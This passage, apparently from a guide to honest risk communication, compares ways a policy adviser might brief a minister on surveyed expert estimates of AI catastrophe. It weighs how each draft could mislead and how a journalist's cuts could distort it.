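If the minister asks about the probability after reading the claim draft, the adviser could repeat that nobody can show these systems are safe, but that would use a true statement to mislead. The honest reply is that experts disagree, with a median of 5% and answers from zero to 70% or more. The adviser doesn't have to withdraw anything, since both sentences in the draft are true whatever the probability. But a minister who had taken the 70% as a measure of alarm will feel misled, and may wonder what else the adviser left out. The draft works better if the minister only has to decide whether to fund better testing, because the probability may never come up.

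The figure draft already gives a probability, so the trouble starts with the minister's next question. If it is "By when?", the adviser has to admit that the survey question had no deadline. If it is "Does everyone think so?", the adviser has to mention the superforecasters' 0.38% and the summit attendees' 25%. This draft arguably hides the disagreement better than the claim draft does, because a single number looks like an estimate the experts reached together. "5%" is also a misleading answer to "How likely do you think it is?" if the adviser's own estimate is 30%.

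With the combined draft, the adviser can say that there is no agreed answer, point to the spread of estimates, and then give a personal estimate or openly decline to give one. The minister will probably then ask about the reasons for the disagreement, such as how fast AI is improving. That is a much better question for an adviser, because there is evidence about it that changes from month to month.

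The main problem with the combined draft is its length. At nearly 100 words, it is more than two and a half times as long as the claim draft, and a journalist will cut it. If only the opening survives, readers get the claim draft, and if only the last part of the third sentence survives, they get a headline about researchers who expect doom. Admitting so much conflict may also cost the adviser some trust, although the minister would probably lose more trust on hearing about it from an opponent. The adviser can limit the damage from cutting by putting the disagreement and the agreement into one sentence:

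AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but 70% of those who answered a large 2023 survey wanted research on reducing AI's risks to get higher priority.
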